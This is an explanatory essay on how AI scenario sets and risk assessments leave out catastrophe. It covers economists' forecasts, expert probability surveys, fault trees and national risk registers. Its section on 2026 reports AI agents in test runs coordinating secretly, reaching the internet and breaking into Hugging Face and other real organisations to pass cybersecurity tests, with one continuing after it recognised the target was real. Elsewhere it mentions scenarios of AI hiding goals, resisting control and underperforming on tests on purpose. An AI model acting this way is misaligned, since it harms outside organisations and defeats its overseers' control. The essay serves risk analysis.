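Hobbs and colleagues decline to give probabilities because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions. Most of what those experts expected for 2030 fell within the two middle scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that their scenarios aren't exhaustive. Leaving out catastrophe is defensible in a paper about AI's abilities, but a government would be mistaken to treat the four scenarios as the full range of outcomes it had to prepare for.

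Karger and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked each person how likely each one was. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* reports that the 69 economists gave moderate progress an average probability of 47% and rapid progress 14%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) also gives 39% for slow progress, and reports 45% for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

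These weights sum to 100%, and the scenarios cover every speed of progress because people were told to choose whichever one fitted best overall. The forecasts of consequences came from separate questions. If progress is rapid, the economists expect annual growth of 3.5%. They also expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest 10% of households to own 80% of all wealth. Karger and colleagues point out that all of these have historical parallels.

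A catastrophe could enter the results only through respondents' own forecasts, and the study's summary of those forecasts would mostly hide it. The headline forecast of 2.5% annual growth is the median response, so it would be the same whether seven of the 69 economists expected a mild recession or the end of the economy.

That is reasonable for a study of what economists expect. It becomes a problem if someone uses the 39%, 47% and 14% as weights in a risk calculation, because they add up to 100% and leave no probability for another scenario. They would have to split the existing scenarios by consequence, for example dividing rapid progress into cases with and without a loss of control.

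The overall chance of catastrophe would then depend heavily on the weights given to each speed of progress. On equivalent questions, the forecaster who writes the blog Bayesian Investor put 3% on slow progress, 48% on moderate and 49% on rapid. If rapid progress carried a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other speeds carried none, the economists' weights would imply an overall chance of 1.4%, and the blogger's would imply 4.9%.

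Other scenario sets are narrower still. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) describes four futures for employment, based on how fast AI advances and how ready workers are for it. Neither driver measures whether AI is safe, so the four futures don't naturally include a catastrophe. That is reasonable in a report about jobs, but a company that used them as its general plan for AI would leave out catastrophe too.

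### Growth, jobs and extinction

Wynne and Derr are the only ones of the six to include extinction as a separate path. Their chart shows US output per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 along several paths. Output has grown by about 1.9% a year through two world wars and the Great Depression. It shoots upwards in one path, where AI ends scarcity, and falls to zero in another, where machines turn against people. Wynne and Derr write that there is little empirical evidence to justify putting much weight on either. They prefer a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, the low end of Goldman Sachs's range of 0.3 to 3 points.

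Richey objects in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two extreme lines don't come from any model. That is fair, but a model wouldn't add much to the end of the extinction line, since output is zero if nobody is alive. It would be more useful to model the timing and probability of extinction, and the chart gives no probability.

"Not much weight" could mean 3% or one in a million, and the difference matters. An extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth for ten years makes output per person about 3% higher. A 3% chance of extinction by 2050 would roughly cancel that gain in expected output per person, even counting extinction only as lost production. A scenario can therefore be in the set and still not affect the conclusion, because nobody has decided how much weight to give it.

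Korinek and colleagues are more explicit about what they leave out. Their model turns assumptions about AI, such as how many tasks it affects and how widely firms use it, into paths for output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. They list catastrophic risks, business cycles and financial disruption among the forces the model omits. They say all of these could be important in any of their scenarios, to which they assign no probabilities.

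Their most dramatic scenario, called extreme change, is extreme mainly in its benefits. Output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and growth reaches 15% a year. The losses fall on cognitive workers. Nearly one in five is unemployed, and cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been. Output is higher than without AI in all three scenarios, and the model has no mechanism by which lay-offs could cut spending and cause further lay-offs. The set therefore leaves out an ordinary AI-related recession as well as a catastrophe.

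The paper discloses the omission and gives no weights, so this too is a defensible choice of scope. But the name "extreme" is unfortunate, because a reader who sees only the three labels could easily mistake the last one for the most extreme outcome possible.

Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, had already shown how much a catastrophe can change the economics. His 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* asks how long a society should keep using a technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time, after which the danger ends and consumption stays where it is. If it stops after T years, its expected utility is proportional to

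e^(−δT) × u(c)

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, e^(−δT) is the chance of surviving for T years, and u(c) is the utility of the consumption reached by then. Continuing is worthwhile until

v(c) = g / δ

where g is the growth rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g / δ is 10. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra consumption.

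Jones takes v to be about 6 today. With logarithmic utility, v rises by 1 for every ten years of growth at this rate, so it reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people would be about 55 times as rich and would have faced about a 33% chance of extinction. If people are more averse to risk, with the η = 2 that Weitzman used for climate change, they should stop after only four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%.

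Without the catastrophe, δ in this model is zero, and society should never stop using the technology, whichever utility function it has. The model is very sensitive to the size of the risk. With growth (g) of 10% a year, raising δ from 1% to 2% a year lowers g / δ to 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society shouldn't start using the technology at all.

The Moody's Analytics set is the closest of the six to the sets banks use to estimate loan losses. It leaves 40% for the baseline and anything else, so a catastrophe could only be in that 40%. There is a good argument for leaving extinction out of a set like this. A bank can't hold capital against the end of humanity, and considering it wouldn't make any lending decision turn out better or worse.

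The argument doesn't apply to catastrophes that a bank and its customers might survive. An AI-assisted attack that shut down payment systems for weeks, or a pandemic that began with an engineered virus, would cause loan losses like any other disaster. If clients use the set to calculate expected losses, leaving such events out is an error unless some of the 40% represents them.

### A threat that arrives after 2030

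The Government Office for Science's five scenarios cover both how fast AI advances and what the consequences are. They differ on six uncertainties, including AI's capability, its security, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In the fastest scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system developed goals during training that include resisting human control, and it hides them. Developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing with China, and the system ends up running critical services.

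In this scenario, nothing catastrophic has happened by 2030. Economic growth matches the post-war boom, although unemployment is above recession levels. The possible catastrophe appears in a short outlook to 2040, which mentions disrupted infrastructure and the use of cyber or scientific abilities to cause harm, and says that in the most extreme case this could pose "an existential threat". Officials who test a policy only against the 2030 conditions would test it against a dangerous situation, but not against the disaster that might follow.

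Take-Off is also the only scenario with the lowest score for security and the only one with the highest score for capability. The Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause serious harm without dramatic improvements in capability. One of its slower scenarios, Open Frontier, has rogue systems that gather resources and evade shutdown, though the damage described is mostly service outages and cyberattacks. An official who thinks rapid progress is unlikely might still conclude that catastrophe is unlikely for the same reason.

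The office's original method for choosing scenarios could have removed a catastrophe. In 2023, it took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It dropped those that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, similarly chosen to be plausible, diverse and thought-provoking. Selecting for diversity helps to keep an unusual future on the list, but voters who want variety may feel that one dark scenario is enough, even if things could go badly wrong in several quite different ways.

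The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihoods is outside its scope, and that its scenarios overlap and don't cover every possibility. It also recommends a separate exercise in which officials add an unexpected shock to a scenario. Its treatment of catastrophe is the most defensible of the six because readers learn that the threat exists and get some idea of how it might develop, without anyone having to agree on a probability first.

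### What experts estimate

None of the six scenario sets gives a probability for a catastrophe, but several groups of researchers have asked people to estimate one. The estimates range from under 1% to over 20%, partly because the researchers asked about very different events.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each of 24 kinds of risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

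The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if governments and companies take no further measures against them. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable measures in place, both estimates fell to about 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above.

These numbers are less startling given the study's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. A loss of $100 billion is about a third of 1% of annual US economic output. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks were already causing more damage than that each year.

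By this definition, even a mild scenario could contain a catastrophe. In Slow Burn, the mildest of the UK government's five futures, AI share prices fall in 2028 and many start-ups collapse, but the UK avoids a recession. Investors worldwide could easily lose more than $100 billion as a result. It is unclear whether any of the experts had such losses in mind, because each could imagine a different way of reaching the threshold. The study therefore can't show that a scenario set needs a 20% weight on mass death.

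It would also be a mistake to add up the probabilities of the 24 risks, because many of them describe the same event in different ways. An engineered virus, for example, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, that chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the joint probability and warn readers not to infer it.

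The panel may also have been more worried than most experts. Some members volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about, so as few as 34 people rated some risks. Of the 826 experts the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

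The second event is part of the first, so its probability can't be higher. Support theory predicts this kind of mistake, because naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. The AI Impacts researchers warned that the wording of questions strongly affected answers, and that their respondents shouldn't be treated as accurate forecasters.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists on particular risks debated for months, with rewards for persuading one another. They still disagreed about AI at the end. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was roughly 3%, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite from the tournament. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%.

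| Who | Event caused by AI | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No date | 5% (median) |
| Tournament specialists | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters | The same | By 2100 | 2.1% (median) |
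| Tournament specialists | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.4% (median) |

The tournament's specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions, so differing definitions can't explain the gap between their estimates. The specialists' estimate was about six times as high as the superforecasters' for mass death and eight times as high for extinction. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to specialise in its risks, which would raise the specialists' estimates. Superforecasters have usually earned their reputation on questions where the world changes slowly, and the habit of expecting slow change could lower theirs.

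A few of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been resolved. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that level in 2025. The superforecasters' larger error weakens the case for trusting their lower figures on AI simply because of their record elsewhere. But it isn't much evidence for the specialists' 3% either, because people can predict the speed of progress well and still misjudge its consequences.

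### Are these probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They reason that a forecaster can justify a probability in one of three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but no species has yet built machines cleverer than itself. The second is to apply a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they predict an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. The third is personal judgement, which they think deserves trust only if the person's earlier judgements have proved accurate.

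Such a record is almost impossible to build for rare events. Suppose a forecaster has given a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none has happened. If 1% was right, that result had a 37% chance of occurring. If the true figure was 0.1%, it had a 90% chance. A hundred forecasts therefore favour the lower figure by only about two and a half to one, even though the two figures differ tenfold. Success on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, doesn't show that a forecaster is accurate about rare events, because a person who is very good at telling 40% from 60% can be very bad at telling 1% from 0.1%.

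Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that, because a percentage looks like a measurement, governments could use it to justify burdensome restrictions on people who have good reasons to reject the estimate. They prefer policies that make sense under many views of the risk, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

Much of the evidence supports doubts about these probabilities. The AI Impacts respondents gave a narrower event a higher probability than the broader event that includes it, and months of argument in the tournament left an eightfold gap between estimates. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what the experts believe, not as real-world frequencies, and accept that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. Yet they also write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable,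 which applies to their figures only if the 10% is more than a summary of belief.

One reply is that if nobody can justify a probability of 5%, nobody can justify 0.01% either, and a policy that ignores the risk depends on the risk being very small. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the unreliability of these estimates as a reason for calm, but it doesn't give officials a number. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept it, since they don't claim to know that the risk is low.

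Some decisions don't need an accurate number. Suppose a government would pay for an inspection programme if the chance of mass death from AI this century were above 0.5%. The superforecasters' 2.1% and the specialists' 12% would both justify the programme, so the government could act without deciding who is right. If its threshold were 5%, the two estimates would lead to opposite decisions, and the government would have to judge which was more reliable. In Jones's model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from 40 years of AI to none, and no survey is nearly that precise.

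The objection is therefore strongest against policies that depend on one particular figure, and much weaker against describing a catastrophe in a scenario set, because a description doesn't need a probability. For example, the UK's Take-Off scenario would be just as useful to officials even if every survey of AI risk were worthless.

Unlike an unweighted set, a set whose weights add up to 100% without including a catastrophe implies that catastrophe has zero probability. That zero is harder to defend than any of the estimates in the table. For a set like the Moody's Analytics one, even an unreliable estimate, given with a range that reflects its uncertainty, would be better than a zero implied by omission.

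## Do AI risk assessments miss ways in which things could go badly wrong?

AI risk assessments do miss some ways things could go badly wrong, and few published ones are complete. Most cover a single kind of danger, or measure what a system can do without estimating how likely it is to cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into another company's systems. Researchers had already described the general danger of losing control of such agents, but a general description doesn't tell readers how likely the harm is or how large it would be.

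A catastrophic outcome here means mass death or economic damage on a national scale. None of the 2026 incidents described below came close to that.

### From hazard to harm

An assessor first lists hazards, which are possible sources of harm, such as an AI model that writes very convincing scam emails. The assessor then traces the pathways, or chains of events, by which each hazard could lead to real damage, and estimates how likely and how severe that damage would be. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) review methods for doing this and argue that the pathways and the estimates depend on each other. An assessor needs the pathways to know which probabilities to estimate, and needs the estimates to compare one danger with another.

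An event tree works forwards from a hazard. In one of the review's examples, a developer releases the scam-writing model without enough safeguards. One branch then has three steps: criminals adapt the model for cyberattacks, existing defences fail to detect the attacks, and an attack reaches critical infrastructure. With invented probabilities of 50%, 10% and 2% for these steps, each given the steps before it, the chance of reaching the end of the branch is 50% × 10% × 2%, or 0.1%.

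A fault tree, like the one for the car that won't start, works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two safeguards must both fail, the assessor multiplies their probabilities, but this is only valid if the failures are independent, and often they aren't. A Bayesian network, a diagram of events joined by arrows, can represent this dependence because it gives the probability of each event under every combination of its causes. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time from all causes. Both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but about 5.3% of the time if there is a 5% chance that poor testing has left a flaw that disables both.

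AI has little historical data to provide such numbers, so assessors mostly ask experts. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity specialists looked at the hardest tasks an AI model could solve, then estimated how likely attackers using that model were to complete one step of an attack. An assessor can also give each step a range instead of a single figure and run thousands of simulations to estimate the overall uncertainty.

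The assessor calculates the expected loss by adding up the probability-weighted losses from each pathway, as a bank does with its scenarios. This table uses invented figures and assumes that the pathways don't overlap.

| Pathway | Yearly probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the power grid | 0.1% | $50bn | $50m |
| Engineered virus | 0.01% | $2,000bn | $200m |
| Faulty medical software | 1% | $1bn | $10m |
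| **Total of listed pathways** | | | **$260m** |
| Accident during testing (not listed) | 0.2% | $50bn | $100m |
| **Full total** | | | **$360m** |

The listed total is 28% too low. Adding a missing pathway can only raise the total, because no pathway can contribute less than zero. The probabilities in a pathway list, unlike the weights in a scenario set, don't have to sum to 100%, so leaving out a pathway lowers the total by its probability times its loss.

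An incomplete list of pathways doesn't prove that an assessment understates the total risk, because the assessor may have overestimated the risk from the listed pathways or counted the same event twice. These errors can partly offset the omission or make the total too high.

### What published assessments leave out

Touzet and colleagues found that public examples of AI risk pathways tended to cover one subject, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually didn't follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. Attempts to estimate risk mostly measured what models could do. A high score on a hacking test is relevant, but an assessor can't learn from it who would use the model, against which target, or what damage would follow.

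Some developers use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can support that claim without working through every possible accident. A good one also considers what might defeat the argument, so it can reveal new dangers. But Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

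A formula can leave out a pathway too. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Wisakanto and co-authors that estimates the chance of a harmful scenario as

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Taken literally, the formula gives a probability of zero to an accident that involves no misuse. Assessors who follow the full method also look for harm from a system's own failures, which they would miss if they used only the formula.

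Assessors can allow for a surprise without describing it. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, considers a delivery business that replaces its warehouse machinery with AI-controlled robots. The robots have no record of failures, so Perrier borrows the record of the older machines and mixes in a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure:

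F(t) = (1 − ε) × F₁(t) + ε × F₂(t)

Here F(t) is the chance that the robots finish a job within time t, F₁ is the same chance for the older machines, and F₂ describes the extreme failures. If ε is 0.1% and an extreme failure takes 1,000 times as long as a normal job on average, the average time roughly doubles. Experts must choose ε by judgement, but everyone can see the number and revise it as evidence arrives. The method covers unexpectedly bad failures in the warehouse, which is already on the list, but it doesn't help with a stage or route that nobody listed.

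### Nuclear reactors and airliners

Nuclear regulators use two kinds of assessment together. In the first, which is probabilistic, analysts combine event trees and fault trees to follow thousands of possible accidents, then estimate the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, the chance that radioactive material escapes, and the harm to people nearby. The first large probabilistic study appeared in 1975. The method spread after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that older methods had struggled to predict.

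The second kind ignores probability. Regulators choose a limited number of severe accidents, and the plant's owner must show that the reactor would survive each of them even if an important safety system failed at the same time. Aviation has similar rules. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens.

Rules like these give some protection against causes missing from the list. An aircraft that can climb after losing an engine is safer whether the engine failed because of a bird, a fuel fault or something no engineer had thought of. But the rules protect only up to the severity the regulator chose. The nuclear industry had decades of practice at listing possible accidents, yet the tsunami that struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011 was more than twice as high as the plant's design assumed.

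Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to use both approaches, with regulators comparing the estimated risks against limits set in advance. They accept that firm guarantees are much harder to give for AI. Engineers design a reactor from parts whose behaviour they understand, while developers train an AI model on data and can't fully explain what results. A model that behaves well in a laboratory may not do so elsewhere, and it might deliberately do badly on a test. The nuclear and aviation industries also had many accidents and near misses to learn from, so their record is a less encouraging guide for a technology that changes every few months.

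Touzet and colleagues also accept that nobody can list every way a general-purpose technology might cause harm. They recommend concentrating on the pathways that contribute most to the total. That is a sensible use of limited time, but an assessor can only rank pathways that somebody has already thought of.

### Writing disasters down and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of the missing pathways. It attributes the gaps partly to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Kates's flood-plain residents shared this belief. The mistake is especially serious for AI because the record is so short.

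They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. Their model treats each type as a series of sudden losses. If λ is the average number of events a year and ξ is the average loss per event, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ.

An analyst who studies only past events might still think of an imagined catastrophe by chance, with probability π. Compared with someone who has deliberately worked through it, that analyst's estimate is too low by an average of

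(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the catastrophe has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would cost $200 billion, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the analyst has a 30% chance of thinking of it, the average shortfall is $700 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues add up the shortfalls over all the imagined catastrophes and show that the analyst also understates how much losses could vary. In another result, deliberate speculation helps most in the early rounds, before other analysts have started to notice the same dangers. (The proof of that result contains a slip. As written, the benefit rises with the analyst's starting level of awareness, when the result says it should fall.)

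The proofs compare the ordinary analyst with a speculator whose estimate is accurate, but in practice that estimate could be wrong. Suppose the true expected loss from a catastrophe is $1 billion and the speculator puts it at $3 billion. Leaving the catastrophe out gives an error of $1 billion, while including it gives an error of $2 billion. Including a missing catastrophe improves the total only if the estimate is less than twice the true figure, and experts' estimates for events that have never happened can differ by much more than a factor of two. Carpenter and colleagues write that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That is true for finding dangers, but a biased estimate can still make the total expected loss less accurate.

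Carpenter and colleagues try to limit exaggeration by dividing the work. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters, people who set prices for risks, estimates its probability and cost. An organiser combines these estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and commissions another story. The underwriters have no attachment to the story, so they may judge it more coolly than the people who wrote it. This works in the model because Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters correct their estimates more for more extreme stories, but they don't test whether real underwriters do.

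The US government's terrorism insurance programme provides a precedent for half of the procedure, because it asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One exercise described a radioactive car bomb in central Atlanta, with a date, a street corner and a wind direction. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers could work out which properties and employees they covered in the area. They only had to estimate losses, not the chance of an attack, so the exercise doesn't show that underwriters can supply the probability.

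Adding detail to a story makes the loss easier to estimate but the probability harder to use. Like a single point in a scenario set, each story has to represent a whole group of similar events, and somebody has to decide which events the group includes. If underwriters instead assign a probability of one in a million to each of 20 exact stories, the total is one in 50,000, even if the chance of some attack of this general kind is one in 1,000. Vivid details could also make estimates too high, since people tend to overrate rare dangers that someone has described to them.

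Carpenter and colleagues discuss other limits, including disasters that set off further disasters, criminals who read the published stories, and AI systems that avoid whatever their overseers have prepared for. They also note that people who speculate for a living may become too confident that little is left to imagine. *Dark Speculation* presents a model and a proposal but does not test the procedure, and it suggests that the best way to find out whether the procedure is useful is to try it.

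### The break-ins of 2026

The events of 2026 offer a check on earlier scenario lists. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another in May, although the company had meant them to work separately. Some later gained access to the internet. In July, during a difficult cybersecurity test, agents pooled what they had learned and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to look for ways to pass the test.

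OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained access to the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the models were able to reach the internet and treated real companies as part of the exercise. In one case the model continued after recognising that its target was real, while in another it stopped.

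Others had anticipated this kind of danger. OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on its o1 model described a cybersecurity test that had broken down. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system and used it to get the answer in an unintended way. In 2025, Touzet and colleagues used people losing control of an AI agent as an example in a diagram, and listed linked failures across several agents among the things assessors should model.

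The developers' policies also covered parts of the problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, its policy on severe risks, tracked models' hacking ability and listed the undermining of safeguards as a research topic. It set thresholds for what models could do but gave no probability of an accident. Anthropic's October 2025 report on possible sabotage by one of its models rated the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. The 2026 break-ins don't contradict that rating, since they weren't catastrophes and involved other models.

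These documents don't show that the developers had never imagined an AI system getting out of a test. They also give no probability that agents in separate tests would join forces, or that a model would attack a real company it believed was fictional. Companies may have internal assessments that are more detailed than their public policies. Without a stated probability, nobody can show that the developers gave these cases too little weight in the strict sense.

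There is better evidence that the companies treated testing as safer than it was. Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needs to change how it models such threats. Both companies ran the tests without some of the protections on their public products because they wanted to measure what the models could do. *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that OpenAI's production safeguards, which weren't running where the incident happened, would have detected it as unsafe.

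A small fault tree shows how the two companies' incidents represent different causes of the same disaster, in which a model under test breaks into an outside organisation. This happens if the model either defeats its isolation or has none because of a mistake, and monitoring doesn't catch it in time. Suppose the first cause has a 1% chance, the second has a 2% chance, and monitoring fails half the time. The total chance is about 1.5%. An assessor who considered only a model breaking out, as OpenAI's model did, would estimate 0.5% and miss the simpler mistake that affected Anthropic.

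The number of tests also matters, because an outcome that is remote in any one test can be likely across many. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An assessor could reasonably call that chance remote for a single run. But if every run independently had that chance, the probability of completing all 141,006 without a break-in would be only about one in 400. The runs weren't independent, since four of the six break-ins involved the same test and the same organisation, but the point holds for any danger that a developer judges one test at a time.

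Judging one agent at a time is a similar mistake. OpenAI reports that by sharing discoveries, the agents could do far more than any of them could alone. A single agent's test score would therefore understate what the group could do. So would a calculation that treated each agent's escape as a separate event, because the agents, like the emergency systems at Browns Ferry, weren't independent.

Sometimes the people assessing the risk didn't know about events that had already happened, or hadn't put the evidence together. OpenAI says that an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. At Anthropic,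 the earliest break-ins dated from April, but nobody noticed them until July, including the two affected organisations that the company had managed to reach. By contrast, Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model that analysts see every catastrophe that occurs and remember every one they imagine.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published an analysis of the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the warning signs in May and June.

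OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It is most useful to an assessor as evidence about the early steps toward a catastrophe, because it shows that agents can get out of a test, cooperate and go unnoticed for days. It provides much less evidence about the later steps, from a break-in to mass death or national economic damage, and those steps determine the probability of a catastrophe.

### National risk registers

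The UK government's National Risk Register describes threats from floods to cyberattacks and, as Touzet and colleagues explain, places them on a grid by likelihood and impact. For each threat, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely ones, so the register deliberately omits part of the tail.

The grid's highest category for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 2 million would get the same score. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected number of deaths is 2 for the first and 2,000 for the second.

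The UK government has mainly treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term change that can make other dangers worse. It analyses chronic risks separately from the emergencies in the 2025 register. AI can still affect entries such as cyberattacks, but losing control of an AI system has no place of its own on the register's grid, so it has no official likelihood to compare with that of a flood or a pandemic.

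In a 2023 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson criticised national risk assessments in general. They argued that governments leave out almost all of the largest risks, including threats to humanity's survival, and don't justify basic choices such as how many years to look ahead. Even when they counted only harm to people alive at the time and gave less weight to later harm, they found that these risks deserved far more attention than their absence from the assessments suggests.

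A disaster with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a tenth of the UK's roughly 68 million people has an expected toll of about 680 deaths a year. But this result depends directly on the probability used, and nobody has a reliable figure for many of these risks, including AI. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge the uncertainty and see it as a reason to involve more experts and the public.

Defenders of registers reply that the registers exist to help hospitals, councils and emergency services prepare. A fire service can't plan for human extinction, and it needs a scenario small enough that it could realistically respond. Many disasters also call for the same things, such as spare hospital beds and backup power, so planners don't need a separate entry for each cause. For example, an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would cut off people's electricity just as a storm would.

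The Covid-19 pandemic supports only part of this reply. The UK's 2017 register included a scenario in which a new infectious disease caused up to 100 deaths, far fewer than Covid-19 did. Its scenario for pandemic influenza had up to 750,000 deaths, more than Covid-19 caused in the UK, so planners who needed only a sense of scale could have used that one. But the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because plans made for influenza didn't suit a different virus.

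The reply is also about responding to a disaster that has already begun, but preventing one requires knowing its cause. Storm damage and an AI-assisted attack have very different causes, even if the blackouts look the same. A register can therefore be good enough for deciding how many generators to buy but a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe.

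## How can an omitted catastrophe be put back, and what does that cost?

A catastrophic outcome here usually means a loss large enough to make a bank insolvent. Forecasters can put an omitted catastrophe back into a scenario set in four main ways: working backwards from failure, reserving some probability for surprises, holding exercises that help people imagine disasters, or adding a named disaster to the list. These methods are better for identifying a catastrophe than for estimating its probability, and overestimating it can waste a lot of money.

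### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts with a loss and looks for scenarios that would produce it, rather than starting with a scenario and calculating the loss, as in an ordinary stress test.

The hypothetical mortgage lender would start by assuming a loss of $250 million, all of its capital. Its staff would first look for a single cause, and a 30% fall in house prices would be enough if losses keep growing as fast as they did between the recession and the housing slump. They would then look for combinations. A 20% fall would cost about $153 million, which the lender could survive. But if it also could no longer get short-term funding and had to sell $1 billion of loans at a 10% discount, it would lose another $100 million and fail. Starting from the loss gives the staff a reason to consider a funding freeze, which they overlooked when they first listed their drivers.

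The *Reverse Stress Testing* chapter of the PRA Rulebook requires UK banks to identify a range of circumstances that would make their business plans unviable and to assess how likely those circumstances are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high, the bank must act to prevent or reduce it. Senior managers or the governing body must review and approve the test at least once a year.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its guidance taking effect in January 2027 defines failure as the point where the market loses confidence in a bank and the bank can no longer do business (PRA, 2026). That can happen well before the bank's capital runs out. If the lender's funders would leave after a loss of $150 million, the 20% fall in house prices would be enough by itself to make the lender fail.

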